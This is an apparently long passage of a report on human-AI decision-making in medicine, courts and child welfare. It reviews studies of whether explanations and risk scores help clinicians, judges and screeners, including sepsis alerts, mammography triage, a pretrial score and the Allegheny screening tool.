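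Suppose the clinician has the patient's whole record and the score of 14%. The software adds a list of contributions: +6 for age, +3 for the blood test and −5 for family history. It computed this list from the record and the score, so every patient with the same record and score gets the same list. The list therefore can't help to separate those who have cancer from those who don't. In symbols, if $x$ is the record, $\hat{y}$ the prediction, $z$ the explanation and $s$ the true state of the patient, then

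$\Pr[s \mid x, \hat{y}, z] = \Pr[s \mid x, \hat{y}]$

An ideal reasoner has the same beliefs with or without the list, so she makes the same decision. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on comparing sources of information. By the same argument, the prediction also adds nothing if the reasoner already has all the inputs.

The proof assumes that she knows exactly how every combination of facts relates to cancer. No clinician does. The score is useful to her because it summarises thousands of patients she has never seen, and an explanation may be useful because it saves her work or corrects a mistake. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner whom it could help:

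- A misinformed person takes in a blurred version of the facts. She may overlook a raised blood marker among forty laboratory results, and the list draws her attention to it.
- A misoptimising person has the right information but chooses inconsistently, perhaps because she is tired. If the list helps her judge how likely the prediction is to be right, she can lean on it more when it deserves it.

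The list doesn't help someone who knows nothing about how the facts relate to cancer or how good the model is, because she can't judge whether +6 for age is sensible. She needs information about the outcome itself, such as how often predictions like this one are right.

Guo and colleagues also disagree with Fok's view that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the prediction. A note that the model is unreliable on poor scans can prompt a clinician to rely on her own examination, even though she can't use it to verify the prediction for a particular patient. Guo and colleagues' broader account seems more useful for a prediction such as a 14% risk, which nobody can check on the spot.

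### The chest X-ray example

Guo and colleagues illustrate the method with a public collection of chest X-rays and hospital records. The decision is whether to biopsy a patient who may have a heart problem, which they defined from the results of two blood tests. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the problem and 0 if not, and not doing one always scores 0.5.

The baseline, never doing a biopsy, scores 0.5, and an ideal user of the X-rays would score about 0.62. The theoretic value is the difference, about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline. That gain is worthwhile, so an explanation has some potential to help.

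They then compared four explanations: two lists of influential features (from LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values), the most similar X-ray with the same prediction, and the most similar one with a different prediction. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the explanation did better with the similar X-rays than with the lists. But each explanation alone was worth far less than 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray.

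The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, but no doctors took part, so this isn't yet good news for designers of explanations. The researchers simulated the "human decisions" by applying a rule to the written radiology reports. Since the two values are almost equal, the simulated decisions on their own must have been little more useful than knowing how common the disease was. This may reflect the rule more than the radiologists, who hadn't written their reports to answer this question. The example shows how to do the calculation, but a hospital would need real decisions before relying on the answer.

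As in their reanalysis of the reliance experiments, the researchers grouped similar cases so that the ideal decision-maker couldn't memorise each patient's diagnosis. A doctor who sees differences between cases in the same group could in principle beat the researchers' estimate of the best attainable result.

### Two experiments seen again

Guo and colleagues also applied the three values to experiments with real participants. In Lai and Tan's hotel review task, people who saw only the model's prediction were poor at spotting fake reviews, so they had a lot of room to improve. Adding highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points.

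Highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, so testing only the real highlights would have overstated their benefit. A test of explanations should include a meaningless explanation for comparison, as a drug trial includes a placebo.

The other reanalysis used two tasks from Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive. None of the explanations raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point, and one lowered it by two points on the beer reviews. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions hadn't already captured. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the disappointing result before the experiment, but they made this claim after seeing the results. Publishing such a prediction before running an experiment would be a better test.

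### What the pooled experiments found

A clinic that can't run a large test can look at experiments done elsewhere. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

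| The combination compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI generally helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than both did together. Results varied widely between experiments. In one that used the same interface for several tasks, the AI alone correctly classified about 73% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine, people alone about 55%, and people with the AI about 69%. For photographs of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%.

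Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing different tasks, and nobody randomly assigned whether the person or the AI was stronger. It also isn't a reason for a clinic to buy a weaker model. Clinicians might then be stronger than the model, and the combination might outperform either alone, but patients could still be worse off than with the stronger model.

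Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), directly compared predictions with and without explanations. Across 11 comparisons, explanations improved performance by 0.07 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. People given both predictions and explanations did 0.59 standard deviations better than people with no AI, but most of that gain could have come from the predictions.

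Some explanations may help even though the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The largest gain came from an insulin-dosing task, in which people who saw examples scored 73% and people who saw only the advice scored 65%, but those groups had only 15 and 8 people. The review also counted confidence scores as explanations, so it can't show whether reasons help more than a probability alone.

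### Did participants have a chance to learn?

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and interprets them more hopefully. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included a version of the experiment in which participants learned the correct answers.

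When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

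The evidence that feedback helps is weak. The positive figure comes from 24 results, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. A clinic could easily test the idea by telling half its clinicians the diagnosis after each practice case and seeing whether they use the explanations better. Giving this feedback would also make the experiment more like normal work, in which clinicians see many patients and eventually learn what happened to some of them.

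### Do the older results apply to present models?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the experiments from 2020 to 2023 used systems that sorted cases into categories, and that they took place before today's leading language models existed. The average loss also varied within that period. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The average of −0.23 is therefore not a reliable forecast for a new system.

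Newer evidence points the same way, though. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results could be used for the second figure, because few researchers had measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work.

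In this review, unlike in the older ones, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over unaided people. The explanations may not be the reason, since the researchers were comparing different experiments. The review excluded simple predictive models, so its results apply more to a doctor consulting a chatbot than to one reading a risk score. The older experiments may be a closer match for a score calculated from age, a blood test and family history, because that kind of model has changed much less.

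The method carries over best from the older experiments. Whatever the model, a clinic has to measure how well it performs both alone and with staff. As models improve, they will more often outperform the people using them, and in the older experiments, that was when adding a person lowered performance the most.

### Common faults

A reader can spot most of the faults below from the published report of an experiment.

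| Fault | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| The model is so strong that people can add nothing | The best attainable score is barely above the model's own |
| A trust questionnaire stands in for performance | Ratings rise, but the number of harmful errors doesn't fall |
| Lay people stand in for experts | Participants do little better than chance without the model |
| Care brings no reward | People answer in seconds and spend no longer on hard cases |
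| Nobody sees the score alone | The report compares the full display only with no help |
| The researchers choose many cases where the model is wrong | Designs that make people more sceptical always win |

A clinic can test the guidance on a representative sample of its own cases, so that it doesn't include too many where the model is wrong. It can also calculate in advance how much a perfect user of the display could gain, since a test can't show much if people can't improve on the model's predictions.

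Measuring trust can help the clinic learn why staff ignore a score, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the quality of their decisions. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may highly trust a system that simply agrees with her, or rely on one she distrusts because she has no choice. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 collected trust ratings alongside measures of behaviour. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than a real model's.

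Members of the public are cheaper to recruit than doctors, and testing with them can show whether people understand a sentence or notice a warning, but not whether a doctor's experience adds anything to the score. In the 2026 meta-analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so their results may also be misleading about the size of the benefit.

Participants who earn the same whether they study a case or guess have little reason to study it, but paying for good answers doesn't guarantee that they will be careful. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers pay participants, found that eight of 97 papers didn't mention incentives, and that experiments had mixed results on whether payment changes the outcome. For a clinic testing its own staff, time may matter more than money. If staff normally have five minutes per patient, a test that gives them twenty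 will show how they decide with more time than they usually have.

### Following up after deployment

A display's effect may be different after a year than after a month, because staff may stop reading it, learn to use it better, or lose the habit of forming their own view. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments pooled in *AutoAnalysis* don't show how people's skills or an organisation's results change over the longer term.

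The clinic can introduce the guidance in a few randomly chosen teams first and add the others over the following months, using the teams still waiting as a comparison group. It should keep recording first opinions, final decisions and diagnoses, and periodically test clinicians on practice cases without the score. If the developers update the model, the clinic should repeat at least a small version of the test, because the earlier result was for the old model.

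Clinicians learn the result of a biopsy within days, but if they decide to wait, they may never hear of the patient again. Even in the group with the full guidance, 156 of 240 biopsies found no cancer. The clinicians would have seen all of those results, but they might never have learned about the 16 cancers they missed. Staff who see only their needless biopsies could gradually become too reluctant to order them, even though the threshold was right. A year later, the clinic should check the records of the patients who waited and show clinicians both kinds of error together.

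## Results from hospitals, courts and child welfare offices

Most of the experiments described so far used volunteers who were not making decisions about real patients or defendants. Researchers have also studied how doctors, judges and caseworkers use scores, often in their ordinary work. The results vary widely, and the model's accuracy explains only part of the variation.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but the early signs resemble those of many less serious illnesses. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a cut-off. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

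*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis.

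It therefore flagged 843 patients who had sepsis, about one in eight of those it flagged. But doctors had already given all but 183 of them timely antibiotics, so a doctor would have had to look into 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the flag might have sped up. An alert is useful when it adds to what the staff already know, and by that measure this one did worse than its AUC suggests.

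The prediction target explains part of the failure. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but the hospital wanted help with the cases they were slow to recognise. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to be AUCs, in which case 53% is close to chance.

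Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version ranked patients better than the first at all four. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's cut-off at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

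| Health system | Cut-off score | AUC | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

A patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Georgia or Ohio. A nurse who moved between these hospitals would have to relearn what the number meant. The study used cut-offs that catch 60% of cases as a benchmark, without judging how many false alarms are acceptable for each early treatment. A hospital would still have to choose its own cut-off.

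The model also produces far more alerts than the last column implies, because it rescores each patient many times a day. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which cuts their number but doesn't make any of them more accurate. The score is also unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan fell in that period.

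Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so the figures leave out untreated cases. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both could also help make its own prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed near their earlier levels after the hospitals introduced the new version, which makes large distortions of this kind less likely. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

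Epic's model for children did worse. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases and only 22% of those among Black children. Only 3% of its alerts were correct. The article also reports, in the model's favour, that a child without an alert is 99% certain not to have sepsis. Software that never raised an alert would have done at least as well on this measure, because only about one child in 880 had sepsis.

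An alert from TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University, opened a page where the doctor had to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived. The page listed the measurements the model had used, with stars beside the most important, and had a section for ordering treatment. At the request of staff, the software raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble, so that doctors would have something to check at the bedside.

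Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts over two years, most of them within three hours. Users of other systems typically respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. At one health system that used Epic's first model, staff acknowledged 13% of alerts in 2023. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. This figure isn't directly comparable with Epic's one in eight, because the doctors who confirmed the TREWS alerts had seen them first.

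A companion study found that patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The company that now sells the system puts the reduction at 18%, according to Healthcare Dive. But the study did not assign response times at random. A doctor may respond faster when a patient's sepsis is obvious or the ward has enough staff, and either could affect survival. The study also compared quick and slow responses to an alert, rather than care with and without the system. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists the commercial version as cleared for sale on 30 April 2026.

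Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses about TREWS. When doctors disagreed with the system, they relied on their own judgement. One said that it "can't help you with what it can't see". The clinicians made little use of the starred measurements because they had no time for them and didn't think that understanding an individual alert would change what they did. They had learned when to trust the system from colleagues, from validation studies and from watching it work. That may be a sound way to learn, but neither the buttons nor the stars gave doctors any guidance on how strong a reason they needed to press "dismiss".

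The strongest evidence on sepsis alerts comes from a small trial of Epic's model at MetroHealth in 2019. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care with the alert hidden, or to usual care plus a flag in the record that was also sent to the emergency department's pharmacist.

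Patients with the visible flag got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. Over the next 28 days they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The hospital did not use more antibiotics or fluids overall. The trial covered one emergency department and a modest number of patients, and it can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist. Even so, a model that ranks patients poorly across a whole hospital, as in Michigan, may still help in one department when a specific person has a set task to do each time it raises a flag.

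### Explanations for a biased model

In the sepsis studies, nobody knew at the bedside which alerts were wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment in which they would know which AI predictions were wrong. They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute breathing trouble. For each patient, the clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause, and chose treatments.

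Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with estimates from a reasonably accurate model, and some with estimates from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map on the chest X-ray. For the biased models, the map highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could in principle see that something was wrong.

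| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat map reduced the damage by 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Regulators and designers often hope that explanations will let doctors catch a faulty model, but there was little sign of that here.

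In the table, the biased model lowered accuracy by more than the unbiased one raised it, and that difference matters more than the effect of the heat maps. Without explanations, a hospital would lose accuracy overall if the model behaved like the biased one for more than about a fifth of its patients (a loss of 11.3 points on those patients against a gain of 2.9 on the rest). With heat maps, the break-even point rises to about a third. These were written cases, and real bias would rarely be so blunt. A doctor with the patient in front of her might also notice more. Still, about two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that a model could be systematically biased in this way. The trial did not test an on-screen warning such as "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80", which would have given participants information about how reliable the estimate was for the patient at hand.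 With the heat map, they had to work that out themselves.

### Radiologists who saw the model's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied more directly how much weight people give a model's prediction. Their 180 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the model's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model had not used. This makes it one of the few experiments in which people had information that the model lacked.

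The model alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. But showing them its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, although showing them the clinical history did. Seeing the model's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was close to 0 or 1, and less accurate when it was in the middle. They also took longer over each case when they had the model's output.

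To find out why good advice did so little, the researchers compared each radiologist's final probabilities with those obtained by combining the radiologist's own reading and the model's probability using Bayes' rule. They found two mistakes. Radiologists gave the model's probability too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, even though both came largely from the same X-ray, which is the double counting described earlier.

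It is hard to correct both mistakes with the same advice. Telling radiologists to trust the model more would address the first, but would make the second worse whenever the same shadow had misled both the model and the radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases to either the model alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the model's help.

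That conclusion depends on how the participants used an unfamiliar tool during an experiment. Radiologists who worked with the same model for a year and learned each patient's diagnosis afterwards might combine its predictions with their own judgment better. The participants also got no advice on how to combine the two. If a radiologist estimates 30% and the model gives 60%, the right answer could be 45%, 60% or something higher than either, and most people, including doctors, don't know which.

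### A score that decides how many people look

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, which used AI differently from the X-ray experiment, had software give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas, but they alone decided whom to call back for further tests.

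The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported on the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often cancers that the radiologists missed.

| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
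| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse, which was the trial's aim. Most screening programmes would have accepted equal results with that large a reduction in work.

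The trial tested the arrangement as a whole. Radiologists may have found some of the extra cancers because of the marks on the images, some because they took more care over images scored 10, and some because they had more time for each image. A hospital that adopted only the marks, or only the single reading, might not get the same result.

The benefit to the women is also less certain than the first row suggests. Screening can find cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused trouble, and treating these does only harm. A record that cancer was found doesn't show whether it was one of these. Some of the additional cancers were of the earliest, non-invasive kind. If all the additional cancers had been dangerous, there would probably have been a larger fall in cancers appearing between screenings, though some would have surfaced only years later.

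The system was useful without radiologists having to work out how much a score of 7 should change their own opinions, because the score had its main effect before they opened the image.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at Penda Health's low-cost primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks the clinician's notes at set points in the visit for mistakes, such as a missing vital sign or a drug that doesn't fit the diagnosis.

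The clinician sees a colour instead of a probability. Green means the model has found no problem. Yellow means there is advice she can open or ignore. Red means the model has flagged a serious problem, and she has to look at the message before she can go on, though she can still reject the advice.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent doctors read the records of several thousand visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

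At first, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning was about the same for clinicians with the tool as for those without it, counting the warnings the model would have given the second group. Penda then trained its staff, appointed colleagues to encourage them, and tracked how often each clinician left warnings unresolved. After that, the share fell to about 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the other. The tool did better with this support than without it, although this before-and-after comparison was not randomized.

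OpenAI helped run the study, and the results may overstate the quality of care. The doctors who counted errors worked from written records, so a clinician who added a missing detail to her notes because of a yellow warning would seem to have taken a better history, whether or not she asked the patient anything new. The reduction in wrong treatments is harder to explain this way, because a prescription records the treatment decision itself.

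Clinicians also had no simple way to tell how often red warnings were right, or whether they were less reliable for some patients, such as infants. The colour showed only how seriously to take the message. Penda could calculate these accuracy figures from the reviewed visits and print them beside the warning.

### A pretrial score in Dane County

More than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use a risk assessment before trial, according to Liu and colleagues. The effects of these tools are hard to measure because courts often adopt them alongside other reforms. New Jersey's jail population fell after the state began using one in 2017, but the state had also changed its bail laws. A county can isolate the tool's effect by giving judges the score in only some cases, as Dane County, Wisconsin, did.

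The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. The county combined these into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge received the scores and the recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen in effect at random by case number, and had only the usual papers in the rest. The judge could disregard the recommendation.

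Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* and found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) asked whether the scores made the decisions more accurate. This is difficult to establish because, when the judge sets cash bail, the court can't observe how the defendant would have behaved if released on his signature alone, so nobody can tell which bail orders were unnecessary.

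Random assignment offers a way round this. The two groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would behave if released on a signature. Some of them get a signature bond and the court sees them behave (call their share $TN$). The others get cash bail that they didn't need ($FP$). Since $TN + FP$ is the same in both groups,

$FP_{\text{with score}} - FP_{\text{without}} = TN_{\text{without}} - TN_{\text{with score}}$

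Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, the judge releases 600 people who go on to behave if he has no score, and 620 if he has one. Then the score must have prevented 20 needless bail orders, though nobody can identify which 20. This assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which is reasonable if defendants never see the score.

In the 1,891 cases they examined, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions when the judge saw the tool's recommendation. They estimated that decisions would generally have been worse if the recommendation had replaced the judge, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who didn't need it. It made this mistake more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

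So the judge was probably right to rely on his own judgment, though the trial can't show whether he could tell which cases called for it. The trial also covered only one county, which may not represent the rest of the United States. And because the same judge saw the tool's scores in half of his cases, they may have influenced how he decided the other half, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

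The judge received a recommendation that didn't include how many needless bail orders the county would accept to prevent one missed court date or one new arrest, which was the assumption he most needed to question. Without it, a judge who thought the tool was too harsh couldn't tell whether he disagreed with its estimate of the risk or with the values built into the recommendation.

### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

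The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in and around Pittsburgh since 2016, predicts whether a child will be removed from home and shows the call screener a score from 1 to 20, like the Colorado model that Zytek and colleagues studied. In most cases the screener decides whether to investigate, but when the score is above a high threshold, the county requires an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to override the score.

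For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

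This is among the most encouraging findings on human oversight, and it contrasts with the volunteers who accepted bad advice about meals. The screeners had two advantages over those volunteers. They had done the job before the tool arrived, and they had information of their own. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the model didn't use, and they could look up many of the records it did use, so they might see a parent's history that the tool had missed. But "wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have shown, so the study doesn't establish that the children involved were safer.

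*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The gap was 9% with screeners making the decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the scores alone. In interviews, screeners said they weighed the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses, such as its reliance on how often people had reported a family.

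The smaller gap doesn't by itself prove that the decisions were better. Nobody knows what the gap would be if the county investigated exactly the families in which a child was in danger, and a screener could also narrow it by missing Black children who needed help. The two studies do show that the overrides were not random. The screeners had information and used it, unlike most of the experimental participants in earlier sections.

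*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues working with the American Civil Liberties Union, criticizes the tool on other grounds. It argues that seemingly technical choices in the tool's design were policy choices, and that the public had no say in them. The inputs include records of jail, juvenile probation and public mental health care, but not of the private treatment that a wealthy family can pay for. Some inputs never expire, so a mother's probation at 15 is still an input for every later report about her children.

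The county mainly replies that the tool never decides alone. Officials dismissed the 20% figure as hypothetical because it describes a system without screeners, which the county has never run. They also argue that the tool should be compared with the earlier system, in which screeners had to make thousands of decisions a year from a phone call and whatever records they had time to find. That argument is strong, and it matches the test that Liu and colleagues propose for any such model. The argument that the figure is hypothetical is weaker than it sounds. If the screeners' corrections keep the disparity down, the county has a reason to protect their freedom to make them, and a mandatory threshold restricts that freedom.

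Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022, shortly after the Associated Press reported on the racial disparities in Allegheny County. Allegheny was still using its own tool in 2023, when the AP reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

The tool doesn't require an investigation at a score of 15, and the county gave screeners no rule for combining the score with what a caller tells them. The screeners seem to have worked out their own way of doing this, and the evidence from the software fault suggests that it worked fairly well. But it depended on their having learned the job without a score, and the county can't assume that later hires will have the same skill.

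### When a score sets something in motion

Some of these organisations attached a specific step to the score, and others showed the score and let the professional decide what to do. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey also attached a step to its score, the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates whether a hospital patient is getting worse. The highest scores automatically trigger a call to a rapid response team. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (2026) reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% across 11 hospitals after they introduced the index.

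| Score | What it set in motion | Result | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis flag at MetroHealth | Notice to a pharmacist | Faster antibiotics, more days out of hospital | Yes |
| MASAI | A second reader, or none | More cancers found with 44% fewer readings | Yes |
| AI Consult | A message the clinician must open | Fewer errors, no clear change in how patients felt | Yes |
| Deterioration Index | A visit from the response team | Fewer deaths | No |
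| Chest X-ray probabilities | Nothing | No average gain in accuracy | Yes |
| Public Safety Assessment | Nothing beyond the recommendation | No clear gain in accuracy | Yes |

The results in the first four rows look better than those in the last two. The randomised pilot in Swiss employment offices, where caseworkers largely ignored a tool's recommendations, belongs with the last two.

The comparison is rough, because the organisations also differed in many other ways. The Deterioration Index result compares patients before and after the rollout, and other things may have changed too. The odds of dying fell by 24% based on the raw death rates, and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. Hospitals may also be keener to publish successes than failures.

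With those reservations, the successful steps were alike in that each brought a case to a person's attention and none determined the final decision. The pharmacist could see that a patient didn't need antibiotics, and the second radiologist could disagree with the first. A false alarm took up a few minutes. Nobody had to work out how far a score of 14 should shift an opinion, which the radiologists in the X-ray experiment found hard. In Dane County, by contrast, the recommendation bore directly on the final decision, and a defendant could lose money or his freedom because of a mistaken one.

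Staff time is limited, though. At RWJBarnabas, the share of high-risk stays in which someone called the response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and a hospital without spare staff would have had to pull staff from other patients to answer the extra calls. A model's mistakes are also more likely to lead to action when a score triggers a fixed step than when it only appears on a screen. During Allegheny County's software fault, a score wrongly raised above the mandatory threshold would have sent an investigator to the family unless a screener objected and a supervisor agreed.
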